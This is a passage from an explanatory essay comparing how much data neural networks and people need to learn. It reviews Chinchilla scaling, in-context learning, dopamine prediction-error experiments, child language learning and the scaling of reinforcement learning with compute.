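With the original constants, $\alpha=0.339$ and $\beta=0.285$, the infinite network needs 8.5 times less data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected constants, 0.348 and 0.366, reduce the saving to 7.1 times. Patel, who made this argument, estimates the saving at about ten times. A network only 20 times larger, which is the ratio of synapses to parameters in his comparison, would need about a quarter of the data. A factor of four or ten is small compared with a gap of 50,000.

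The result depends on the starting point, however. Developers often train small models on far more data than the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. According to the corrected formula, an infinitely large network could match a model with 8 billion parameters and 16 trillion training tokens using about 1/175 of the data. This is a long extrapolation, since Hoffmann and colleagues used at most about 500 billion tokens, but it shows that a small network can use data very inefficiently. That may matter for self-driving cars, whose networks have to run on a computer in the car.

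The formula also treats the effects of model size and data as separate, which fails when data are scarce. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million tokens, repeating the data. The loss from having too little data grew with model size, whereas the Chinchilla formula predicts that it stays the same. Extra parameters therefore help less than the formula suggests when data are scarce, which makes size an even weaker explanation of people's data efficiency, at least with current training methods.

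Better training methods might reduce the amount of data AI systems need. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how well a model could do with unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens, which happens to be Patel's figure for a human upbringing. With the usual methods, models that were too large or were trained on the data too many times began to memorise it and got worse at predicting new text. The researchers prevented this with weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero, at up to 30 times the usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Extrapolating from their results, they estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best combination of these techniques.

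Even if that gain multiplied the one from an infinitely large network, the total would be about 40-fold, which is about 1/1,000 of the smallest gap in Patel's word count. But the Chinchilla formula describes only one way of training networks, so it can't rule out a much better one. Branwen speculates that enormous networks might generalise more as people do if they were trained on small, varied datasets with very large updates.

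### Learning from the prompt

The data counts so far include only examples that change a model's parameters. A trained model can also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt lists the invented words "dax, daxoo, blick, blickoo, wug", a capable model will probably continue with "wugoo". In the expression $\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})$, the examples are part of the text after the bar, so they change the model's predictions without changing its parameters $\theta$.

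It is fairer to compare an adult learning something new with a model learning in context, since the adult has already grown up and the model has already been pretrained. On this view, pretraining is slow but produces a model that learns quickly. Branwen argues that networks do about as well as people or animals when the comparison is like for like. The examples include in-context learning, training on child-sized amounts of text, and experiments that raised chickens in virtual reality and compared their vision with a network's. In another experiment, a model learned an unfamiliar language from a book.

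Patel objects that models remain slow learners even after pretraining. To add a skill such as polishing Word documents, developers pay at least hundreds of specialists to write examples and marking schemes, whereas an educated person, he notes, doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. Training with GRPO can also take hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

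Developers may buy more data than a model needs. They want the model to work reliably on many variations of a task, and they may be able to afford the excess because one training run serves every user. But much of this spending would be hard to explain if a few examples in a prompt were always enough.

Part of the explanation is that in-context learning doesn't last. A person who has worked through a few examples can often still use the method the following week, but a model loses what it has learned once the examples are no longer in its prompt, unless someone supplies them again or trains it further. If that training uses GRPO, the model again learns from a single score spread over thousands of tokens.

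## Do brains learn from reward prediction errors?

Animals also have to learn from delayed rewards, and their brains may do it with something like temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate of future reward using the next one. The evidence comes from dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release into areas involved in motivation and choosing actions.

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared this theory with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light came on, and the neurons fired a burst at the light and no longer responded to the juice.

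When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired well below their background rate at exactly the moment the juice would have come. That moment was more than a second after the light, and no other signal marked it, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of the time.

The temporal-difference error (the reward plus the next estimate, minus the current estimate) matches all of these observations. Suppose the juice is worth 1, there is no discounting, and the monkey expects nothing until the light comes on.

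| Event | Reward | Next estimate | Current estimate | Error | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Light, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Juice, after training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| No juice, after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Dip |

The light still produces an error after training because the monkey can't predict when it will come on.

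The match is less exact when the juice comes at an unusual time. The neurons again fired a burst if the juice came half a second early or late, but their firing dipped at the usual time only when the juice was late. If the monkey's prediction depended only on the time since the light, their firing would have dipped in both cases. The theory therefore needs a further assumption, such as that early juice cancels the prediction.

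The dopamine signal carries a single number to many parts of the brain. Schultz and colleagues warn that an animal that can't tell which event caused the signal may learn the wrong behavior, such as approaching food when it is thirsty. But unlike GRPO's advantage, the signal changes from moment to moment, which narrows the possible causes.

### Does the signal cause learning?

The monkey recordings show that dopamine correlates with prediction errors, but not that dopamine causes learning. A phenomenon called blocking allows a more direct test. Once a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, it learns little about a light that later comes on with the tone. The temporal-difference explanation is that the rat already expects the food, so there is no error to learn from.

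Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, created an artificial prediction error in this situation. They used rats whose dopamine neurons had a light-sensitive protein that let a laser switch them on, and stimulated the neurons for a second whenever the expected sugar water arrived. One control group got the laser but lacked the protein, and another got the stimulation between trials.

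When the team later presented the light alone, the rats that had received stimulation with the sugar water spent more time at the feeding port than either control group. The difference was clear on the first test trial, but over all three trials it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

A second experiment gave stronger results. The team replaced the expected sugar water with plain water, which should cause a negative error and make rats lose interest. Stimulating the dopamine neurons as the water arrived kept the rats coming back to the port. The next day, without any stimulation, these rats still went to the port sooner after the tone than the others did, although they didn't stay there longer.

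Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the stimulation simply made the drink more enjoyable. They stimulated the neurons while rats drank one of two flavours they liked equally, and the rats did not come to prefer that flavour. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) describes an experiment with similar methods in monkeys. After 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys learned to prefer a picture followed by juice and dopamine stimulation over one followed by juice alone.

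It is less clear what the animals learn from this stimulation. In temporal-difference learning, a positive error makes the preceding cue more valuable. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events followed which, with and without rewards. The rats learned to associate the cues with the events that came next, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves.

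*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo et al., 2025) also found that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards. Dopamine may therefore also help an animal learn a world model, which would be a form of self-supervised prediction.

### Different neurons, different errors

Ordinary temporal-difference learning estimates only the average reward, so it assigns the same value to a cue that always brings 5 drops of juice and a cue that brings 0 or 10 drops with equal probability. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) tested whether dopamine neurons collectively learn the whole distribution of rewards.

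In this theory, some neurons give more weight to good surprises and others to bad ones. Let $\alpha^+$ and $\alpha^-$ be the weights that a neuron gives to positive and negative errors. For the cue that brings 0 or 10 drops, the neuron's prediction $V$ stops changing when the upward and downward corrections balance:

$$\tfrac12\alpha^+(10-V)=\tfrac12\alpha^-V,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{10\,\alpha^+}{\alpha^++\alpha^-}.$$

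For the uncertain cue, a neuron that weights positive errors three times as heavily as negative ones settles at a prediction of 7.5 drops, and one with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. For the cue that always brings 5 drops, both settle at 5. The spread of predictions therefore shows how uncertain the reward is. A reward of 6 drops after the uncertain cue should also produce a negative error in the first neuron and a positive error in the second.

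Dabney and colleagues recorded from single neurons in the midbrains of mice and concluded that the recordings were strong evidence for this theory. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarises their findings. The neurons switched from dips in firing to bursts at different reward sizes, and each neuron's switching point was related to how it weighted positive and negative errors. The researchers could also reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the recordings. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports a similar pattern in single neurons of the primate cortex.

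These results extend the temporal-difference account, but some dopamine signals are unrelated to the value of a reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go to one port after mostly low sounds and another after mostly high ones. They measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the rear part of a brain region involved in choosing actions. Dopamine there rose when a mouse turned away from the recorded side of the brain and barely responded to the sounds or the rewards.

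Greenstreet and colleagues interpret this signal as an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its brain predicted that action. If a mouse goes left after a low sound 60% of the time, going left gives an error of 0.4, which falls to 0.05 once the mouse goes left 95% of the time. The dopamine response likewise shrank with training, and grew again when the team replaced a familiar sound with white noise. When they stimulated dopamine release as the mouse chose a port, the mouse became more likely to make the same choice after that sound on later trials.

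Learning from action prediction errors is much like next-token prediction, except that the correct answer is the action the animal has just taken. On its own, such learning would only strengthen existing habits. In the team's computer model, a learner that used only action prediction errors never learned the task, because it kept repeating its random choices. A learner that used both kinds of error learned faster than one that used only reward prediction errors.

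The results in mice were consistent with this account. Destroying the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum slowed the mice's learning and lowered their best performance. Temporarily switching off neurons in the tail itself had little effect early in training, and the effect began to grow consistently only once the mice chose correctly more than about 65% of the time. The mice seem to learn what to do from reward and then form a habit through repetition.

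### Looking back from the reward

A more fundamental challenge concerns the part of the brain where the evidence for reward prediction errors is strongest, the nucleus accumbens. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that dopamine there marks events whose causes are worth learning. When a reward arrives, the animal searches its memory for what came before. Their algorithm, ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), checks whether a cue precedes rewards more often than chance would explain, then uses Bayes' rule to turn the answer into a prediction:

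$$p(\text{reward}\mid\text{cue})=p(\text{cue}\mid\text{reward})\,\frac{p(\text{reward})}{p(\text{cue})}.$$

For example, suppose a tone sounds ten times and a reward follows each time, but the animal also gets ten rewards without a tone. Looking back, it finds that a tone came before half of the rewards. Rewards are twice as common as tones, so the predicted probability of a reward after a tone is $0.5\times2=1$.

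ANCCR can reproduce blocking and many of the other results that made the temporal-difference account popular. Jeong and colleagues therefore ran eleven tests on which the two theories disagree, and report that the results favoured ANCCR. In the first, mice new to the experiment got drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response to the drops grew over time in every mouse, even though the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop. The temporal-difference account predicts that the response should shrink slightly, because the drops become less surprising as the mice come to expect them.

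In another test, researchers trained mice on a sequence of two cues followed by a reward, and inhibited their dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. Under the temporal-difference model, this should have stopped the mice from learning about the first cue, but all of them learned about it.

Some of the other tests are weaker. When the team lengthened the delay between a cue and its reward from 3 seconds to 9, the dopamine response to the cue did not change significantly, although discounting should have reduced it. But if the mice discounted rewards by only 1% per second, the expected reduction would be about 6%, which would be hard to detect. The team also found no sign that the dopamine burst moved gradually back from the reward to the cue, as it does in simple temporal-difference models, but they acknowledge a discrepancy with another recent study.

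Defenders of the temporal-difference account reply that Jeong and colleagues tested too simple a version of it. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave mice extra rewards between the usual pairings of a cue and a reward. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in response to the original cue, and their dopamine response to it fell. When a different cue announced the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response to the original cue changed.

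With both kinds of extra reward, any given reward is less likely to have come after the original cue, so the team argues that ANCCR wrongly predicts a decline in both cases. A temporal-difference model can explain the results if it also assigns value to the time between trials. Unannounced rewards make this waiting time more valuable, so value rises less when the cue arrives.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends ANCCR by suggesting that mice treat two cues as similar if both lead to the same reward. When a second cue announces the extra rewards, every reward still follows a cue, which would protect the original association.

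Each side can therefore explain the other's results by adding an assumption about how mice represent cues or time. Jeong and colleagues admit they can't rule out every version of temporal-difference learning, and complain that this flexibility makes the theory unfalsifiable at present. The same complaint applies to ANCCR if its defenders can decide after an experiment which cues the mice treated as similar.

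In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026), Dudhabhate and Costa call the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They nevertheless expect researchers either to improve the temporal-difference framework significantly or to abandon it. (Costa also led the study of neutral cues.)

### Fewer rewards, further apart

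Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory, which developed ANCCR, has since found a pattern that ordinary temporal-difference models don't explain. Burke, Taylor and colleagues taught mice that a short tone meant sugar water about 1.25 seconds later (*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, 2026). Different groups of mice waited different lengths of time between trials. The last column below is this wait multiplied by the number of tone-reward pairings.

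| Time between trials | Pairings needed to learn | Approximate total time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

With gaps of up to 10 minutes between rewards, mice learned ten times as much from each reward when rewards were ten times rarer. This pattern broke down at one hour, because it would have required the mice to learn after only 1.3 pairings.

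The slower groups also had fewer trials each day, which might have kept the reward novel or given the mice more time to consolidate their learning overnight. To check this, the team gave another group only six trials a day, one minute apart. These mice learned no faster per trial than the usual one-minute group. The time between rewards mattered more than the time between tones. When only half the tones led to a reward, mice needed 45 rewards to learn instead of about 90.

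ANCCR explains this because the two parts of its calculation have to cover the same stretch of the past. The animal updates the overall rates of cues and rewards continuously, but it updates $p(\text{cue}\mid\text{reward})$ only when a reward arrives, so each update has to be larger when rewards are rarer.

Researchers can choose the learning rate $\alpha$ in temporal-difference learning. When Burke and colleagues made $\alpha$ proportional to the time between rewards, a temporal-difference model matched the licking almost as well as ANCCR did, though it failed to reproduce the final strength of the dopamine response. They consider this fix ad hoc, but the spacing effect is still better evidence against a fixed learning rate than against prediction errors.

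The effect also complicates comparisons of sample efficiency. One group of mice needed ten times as many examples as a similar group, solely because the researchers spaced the examples differently. If we measure learning speed by counting examples, an animal can therefore look like a fast or a slow learner depending on the spacing.

### How long a delay can dopamine bridge?

All these experiments used short delays. The monkeys waited a little over a second for their juice, and the longest fixed delay was 9 seconds, used by Jeong and colleagues. Schultz and colleagues wrote in 1997 that it was not yet clear how far ahead such predictions could reach. None of the later experiments shows dopamine linking a cue or an action to a reward that comes hours later.

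Under ANCCR, animals might be able to learn over longer delays when rewards are rare. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026), ANCCR's memory of earlier events fades at a rate that depends on the time between rewards, so an animal rewarded every hour could look back further than one rewarded every minute. Burke and colleagues did not test this, because they kept the delay between the tone and the reward the same in every group.

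Temporal-difference learning can work over a longer delay if reliable signs of progress appear along the way. In the model of Schultz and colleagues, if one light predicts a second light and the second predicts juice, the prediction error moves to the first light. A person working towards a distant goal might similarly learn from each sign that the work is going well, if they already know what the signs mean.

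Without such signs, the simplest form of temporal-difference learning would be far too slow, because value moves back only one step per repetition. With steps of one second, the learner would have to repeat the same hour 3,600 times before the value reached the start of that hour. A delay of half a year would require about 16 million repetitions, far more than the number of times anyone sows a field or takes an exam.

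Using longer steps, or waiting for the actual result instead of relying on the next estimate, would reduce the number of repetitions. But the learner would still have to work out which of the many things that happened over half a year mattered. Good exam results may well cause a burst of dopamine, but linking them to a decision made months earlier probably requires memory and reasoning, or advice from someone who already knows what works.

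Some animals can learn over longer delays in special cases. A rat that falls ill hours after tasting a new food will often avoid that food afterward. But this learning involves sickness rather than reward, and it works much better for tastes than for sights or sounds, so it doesn't suggest a general ability to learn from delayed outcomes.

The dispute over ANCCR is about what dopamine signals and how the brain calculates it. Both sides accept that dopamine guides learning about rewards, and the stimulation experiments support this whichever theory is right. Brains therefore have a teaching signal driven by reward. But the animals in these experiments were learning which cue came before juice or sugar water, or which of two ports to visit. The results don't show how much of their other learning depends on the same signal.

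## How much of what people learn depends on reward?

The claim that reward drives learning can mean that reward motivates people to learn, that it affects what they attend to, or that it supplies the information they learn. Suppose a parent promises a girl an ice cream if she learns 20 Spanish words. The promise motivates her to open the book. If it covers only the names of animals, she will skip the page about furniture, so the promise also affects what she attends to. But she learns from the book that *perro* means dog. She would learn it from reward only if she had to guess the translations and heard nothing but "right" or "wrong".

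Reinforcement learning uses reward in this last way, as the signal that changes what the learner knows or does. Dopamine seems to work this way when animals learn about juice and sugar water. How much other learning such a signal explains depends on what is being learned.

### Learning a maze without food

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats through a maze with 14 junctions once a day. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and a third found food only from day 11. The rats kept running into dead ends while they found no food. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* shows that on day 12, after a single meal, the third group did as well as the rats that had found food every day. This suggests that they had been learning the route before they found any food.

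Simple reinforcement can hardly explain such a sudden change. With one-step temporal-difference learning, the first meal would have raised the value of only the last part of the route. Crediting the whole run would have strengthened the wrong turns along with the right ones. A more natural explanation is that the rats had learned the layout in the first ten days and began to use it once there was food. Psychologists call this latent learning. The food seems to have changed the rats' behaviour more than their knowledge. Ormrod (2008) concludes that reinforcement may matter less for learning than behaviourists had thought.

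The rats in the third group may have had some reward before day 11, though. The experimenters took them out of the maze after each run, which a rat may well find rewarding, and even the rats that never found food improved somewhat.

*Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice* reports a cleaner experiment. People and mice first heard sounds, each followed by a particular picture or light, with no reward. They then learned that half of these visual cues predicted a reward. In the final test, they heard only the sounds. Both species expected a reward after the sounds that had been paired with rewarded cues, although no sound had ever come directly before a reward. They could do this only by using the links between sounds and cues that they had learned without reward.

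### Learning to talk

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), the psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to explain language through reinforcement. He believed that methods developed with animals could be extended to people "without serious modification". The linguist Noam Chomsky quoted that line in his famous attack on the book, *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), and replied that all children master grammar remarkably quickly, in much the same way and largely regardless of intelligence. He also complained that Skinner used the word "reinforcement" so broadly that it explained nothing. Skinner had even applied it to writers whose work might find readers centuries later.

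Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon tested part of the reinforcement account in 1970, using recordings of three children talking with their parents. When one girl said "Her curl my hair", her mother approved, because she was curling the girl's hair. When another said "There's the animal farmhouse", her mother corrected her, because the building was a lighthouse. The linguist Paul Seedhouse quotes their conclusion that there was not "even a shred of evidence" that approval depended on correct syntax. Brown and Hanlon noted the paradox that children raised this way become adults who speak grammatically but are not especially truthful.

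Being understood could be a reward too, but the parents responded sensibly to ungrammatical sentences about as often as to grammatical ones. Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman later studied 40 mothers with children aged two to five and confirmed that approval did not depend on grammar. They also found that mothers of two-year-olds were more likely to repeat a sentence if it was ungrammatical. Parents often correct a sentence as they repeat it, and hearing the correct version gives the child much more information than approval or disapproval would.

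Chomsky thought that children must be born with much of what they need for grammar. But even if reward doesn't teach grammar, children could learn much of it from what they hear. In 1996, Jenny Saffran and two colleagues played eight-month-old infants two minutes of made-up speech, with no pauses between the words. *Speech Stream Composition Affects Statistical Learning* gives "gikoba", "tokibu", "tipolu" and "gopila" as examples of such words. Within a word, each syllable always leads to the same next one. At the end of a word, any of the other three words can follow, each with a probability of one third. A listener who had learned the pattern would get no surprise within a word and $-\log_2(1/3)=1.6$ bits of surprise at the start of the next.

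The infants picked up the pattern. According to *Structured Sequence Learning*, they looked longer when they heard sequences that straddled two words (such as "kobato") than when they heard the words. The words had occurred more often than these sequences, but infants could still tell them apart in a later experiment that removed this difference.

Fló, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical learning beyond words in human neonates*, found the same ability in babies one to four days old. They played four syllables a second, grouped into two-syllable words, and recorded the babies' brain activity. During two minutes of listening, the recordings began to show a rhythm of two beats a second, matching the words, even though the voice changed at random from one syllable to the next. Another group learned patterns in the order of the voices when the syllables were random.

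Nobody rewarded the babies for any of this. They may find some sounds more interesting than others, which could keep them listening, but they can't learn from their interest which syllable comes after "gi".

Finding words is only a small part of learning a language, and rats, dogs and chicks can also learn such probabilities. Language models are better evidence that a learner can learn grammar from examples alone, since next-token prediction teaches them to write grammatically without any reward. But they need far more text than a child hears, so they don't show that children learn grammar the same way.

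### Repeating what worked or making a plan

Reward should matter more when people choose between options with different rewards. Even then, they can learn from a reward in two ways. A model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat the action that came before the reward, much like a model trained with a policy gradient. A model-based learner learns what each action leads to and uses this to plan. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains that the model-free method needs less computation, but a model-free learner can't adjust to a change until it has experienced the consequences.

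*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a game that separates the two. In each round, a player chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a green screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. The player then chooses between two options on that screen, each with its own slowly changing chance of paying money.

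Suppose a player chooses A, lands on the blue screen by chance and wins. A model-free player will be more likely to choose A again. But a player who plans will calculate the value of each symbol from the expected winnings on the two screens, $v_G$ and $v_B$:

$$Q(A)=0.7\,v_G+0.3\,v_B,\qquad Q(B)=0.3\,v_G+0.7\,v_B.$$

If the win raises $v_B$ by 0.1, the value of A rises by 0.03 and the value of B by 0.07. The player should therefore become more inclined to choose B, even though choosing A led to the win.

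| Last round | Model-free player | Model-based player |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Repeats the symbol more | Repeats it more |
| Usual screen, no win | Repeats it less | Repeats it less |
| Unusual screen, win | Repeats it more | Repeats it less |
| Unusual screen, no win | Repeats it less | Repeats it more |

The 17 people played about 200 rounds each, and their choices showed signs of both strategies. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two to each person's choices, the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based.

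The estimated model-free share may be too high. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020), players who received more detailed instructions made mainly model-based choices, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, the same researchers explain that a player who plans with a wrong idea of the rules can look partly model-free. For example, a player who chooses A and unexpectedly reaches the blue screen might conclude that A now leads to blue. After a win there, this player would choose A again, as a model-free player would.

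Both kinds of player need the payouts to learn which options are good. But the planner also has to know that A usually leads to green, which a player could learn from the instructions or from rounds that pay nothing.

### Is simple reward learning really memory and habit?

Even tasks that seem to require only learning from reward may depend on other processes. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets from 594 people. In each block, people had to learn which of three keys went with each of two to six pictures. After each press, they found out whether it was correct.

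Collins examined which wrong keys people pressed. Each picture has two wrong keys, so suppose someone has already pressed one of them three times and the other once. If bad results make people less likely to repeat an action, the next mistake should more often be the key pressed only once. People did show this pattern when they had only a few pictures to learn. With six pictures, it disappeared in four of the five datasets that included blocks of that size. In two datasets, people's later mistakes in the larger blocks even tended to be the ones they had already made more often.

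The best explanation combined two processes. Working memory, which holds a few facts in mind for a short time, learns the right key at once but soon forgets it. A slower, habit-like process strengthens the link between a picture and whichever key the person pressed, right or wrong. If $Q$ is the strength of a link in ordinary reward learning and $H$ its strength in the habit process, the simplest versions of the two rules are

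$$Q\leftarrow Q+\alpha(r-Q),\qquad H\leftarrow H+\alpha(1-H),$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct press and 0 for a wrong one. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1 and a starting strength of 0.3, a wrong press lowers $Q$ to 0.27 but raises $H$ to 0.37.

The habit process would never learn the task on its own, because it would strengthen mistakes too. But working memory leads people to press the right key more often than the wrong ones, and the habit process then makes that choice more automatic. In Collins's simulations of a simpler task, a learner that combined the two processes ended up with habits that looked as if they had been learned from reward. Mice seem to form habits in a similar way, using errors in predicting their own actions.

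Feedback still matters in this account, because people use it to find out which key press was correct. They then hold that fact in working memory, and a teacher could supply the same fact by naming the right keys.

The same combination also best explained a version of the task in which a correct press got positive feedback only 92% or 77% of the time. But Collins does not rule out ordinary reward learning. A model with all three processes fitted the data less well but could reproduce the pattern of mistakes, and reward might play a larger role in other tasks. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reports mixed evidence from a game with four options. People's estimate of the option they had just chosen was its latest reward, as if they had memorised it, but their estimates of the other options changed gradually.

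### Hitting a target

Karpathy thinks people use reinforcement learning mostly for motor tasks, such as throwing a ball at a hoop. But a player who misses can see that the ball fell short or went too far left. This gives the player more information than a reward alone, because it shows which way to adjust the next throw.

People can keep learning from such errors even when it makes them less successful. In 2006, Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer had people move a cursor to a target while the computer turned the cursor's path by 45 degrees. The researchers told them to aim 45 degrees to the other side, and they hit the target straight away. But with practice, their movements drifted and they began to miss, because their motor systems were still correcting the difference between where they aimed and where the cursor went. A learner driven only by success would not have made that correction,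 since people were already hitting the target without it.

Reward can also change how people move. In a 2011 experiment by Jun Izawa and Reza Shadmehr, people who found out only whether they had succeeded still learned to redirect their reaches. Unlike people who could see a cursor representing their hand, they did not change their sense of where their hand was. Reward is probably most useful where an error has no obvious direction, such as when a high jumper has to choose between two techniques.

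### What an entrepreneur learns in ten years

Learning from reward alone becomes far less plausible when the result takes years to arrive. In his interview with Karpathy, Patel gives the example of a woman who starts a business and finds out ten years later whether it succeeded. She has gained a lot of experience by then, but not because her brain strengthened or weakened everything she did along the way.

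If she made 10,000 decisions and only one mattered, she would have to run about 10,000 businesses for a policy gradient to pick it out from the noise. At ten years each, that would take 100,000 years.

She learns faster because she gets other feedback and can interpret it. If she expects a price cut to bring in 50 customers and it brings in five, she learns something about her market within weeks, whether or not the company survives. If she asks customers why they left and several say that the product took two days to install, she has a likely cause without comparing thousands of decisions. She can also learn from other people's failures, such as when an older founder tells her to keep six months' cash in reserve.

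Subgoals shorten the delay further. A target of ten paying customers by June gives her a result within months, and she can then reflect on why she met or missed it. Karpathy contrasted this kind of review with reinforcement learning, and says that people do something similar when they read, by thinking the book through and discussing it with friends. In October 2025, he saw no equivalent in language models, though methods such as self-distillation from error messages now do a little of this.

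None of this is fully reliable. A founder who meets every hiring target may still go bankrupt, and one who succeeds by luck may credit an irrelevant habit. Reflection gives people an estimate of what mattered, and that estimate can be biased, like those of a critic or a process reward model. People accept some bias because they can't wait for thousands of results. The hope of success still matters throughout, since it gives the founder a reason to ask the questions and affects which ones she asks.

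### Where the researchers disagree

Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning, considers experience and reward central to intelligence. In Patel's summary of this view, an animal has to make sense of the world without labels. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Sutton, argues that AI should also learn mainly from its own long-running experience, because imitating human data can't take a system far beyond what people already know. The AI would pursue rewards based on measurable results, such as a student's exam scores.

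In a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton said that an agent learns how the world works from all its sensations, not only from reward, which is a small but crucial part.

Karpathy thinks this picture underestimates evolution. A zebra can run within minutes of being born, too soon to have learned how. He suspects much of what looks like learning is the brain maturing, and that people hardly use reinforcement learning for problem-solving. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, disagrees. He thinks people do use it for intellectual tasks. His reason is that assuming this helps him predict his own behaviour and other people's. He adds that people do better than pure reinforcement learning because they also choose what to train on.

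LeCun's cake analogy made the case that reward provides too little information to teach most of what an intelligent system needs. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, makes a related argument about the brain. It has about $10^{14}$ synapses, and a person lives for about $10^9$ seconds, so experience would have to supply

$$\frac{10^{14}}{10^{9}}=10^5$$

pieces of information per second to provide one for each synapse. Even a pass or fail every second would supply only one bit for every 100,000 synapses. Hinton concluded that people must learn mostly from what they perceive, without labels or rewards.

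This is a good reason to doubt that reward sets most of the brain's connections, but a weaker reason to think that experience must supply $10^5$ pieces of information per second. A network can learn useful things without enough data to determine every parameter. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might inform AI, guesses that visual data make up more than 99% of what the senses take in, and blind people do well without them. Cutting $10^5$ pieces per second by 99% would still leave 1,000, far more than any reward provides.

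Byrnes thinks that the brain uses model-based reinforcement learning. On this view, people learn to predict the world without needing reward, but reward shapes what they do with their predictions. The LessWrong essay Byrnes was commenting on also discusses the possibility that inborn rewards such as curiosity help people gather better data. Agent57, a program that got bonuses for finding new situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in a common test set. But according to the essay, Byrnes doubts that the choice of rewards explains much of the gap between people and AI, and attributes more of it to an undiscovered method of model-based learning.

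Much of this disagreement is about the word "reinforcement". Karpathy uses it for strengthening whatever came before a good result, so the entrepreneur's reflections don't count. Daw and colleagues also apply it to planning with a learned model, so the entrepreneur would be using reinforcement learning whenever she used what she knew to pursue success. Karpathy's claim that people barely use reinforcement learning therefore need not contradict Byrnes's claim that the brain depends on it. Mowshowitz may also be using the word more broadly than Karpathy does.

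Karpathy and Mowshowitz could also disagree on a factual question, whether success gradually strengthens habits of thought, as when a student keeps trying proof by contradiction because it has worked before. Collins's results favour Karpathy, since reward did not seem to strengthen anything gradually even in a simple task, and Mowshowitz offers only his own impressions. But habits that take years to form could work differently from those people pick up in one laboratory session.

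Byrnes says that the brain has no "true" imitative learning of the kind language models do in pretraining. On his account, people may learn from watching others, but they copy what they see only if they want to. The children of immigrants, for instance, usually end up with their friends' accents rather than their parents'. This fits Byrnes's account if the children want to sound like their friends, but they may just hear their friends more.

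## How fast do capabilities grow as more computing goes into reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning can be worth doing despite its inefficiency, as long as models keep improving when developers do more of it. OpenAI published early evidence on this in September 2024, when it announced o1, its first reasoning model. One chart plotted o1's accuracy on the AIME against the computing spent on reinforcement learning. Another plotted accuracy against inference computing, the computing a model uses to answer a question, which grows with the length of its reasoning. On each chart, accuracy rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with every tenfold increase in computing.

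The inference chart was steeper, and Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), worked out what the difference implies. With 100 times more inference computing, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%. Ord read the second slope as half the first. A rise from 20% to 80% would then take four tenfold steps of reinforcement learning instead of two, or 10,000 times more computing instead of 100. (The rounded percentages give 4,300 times, which is close enough for slopes read off a chart.)

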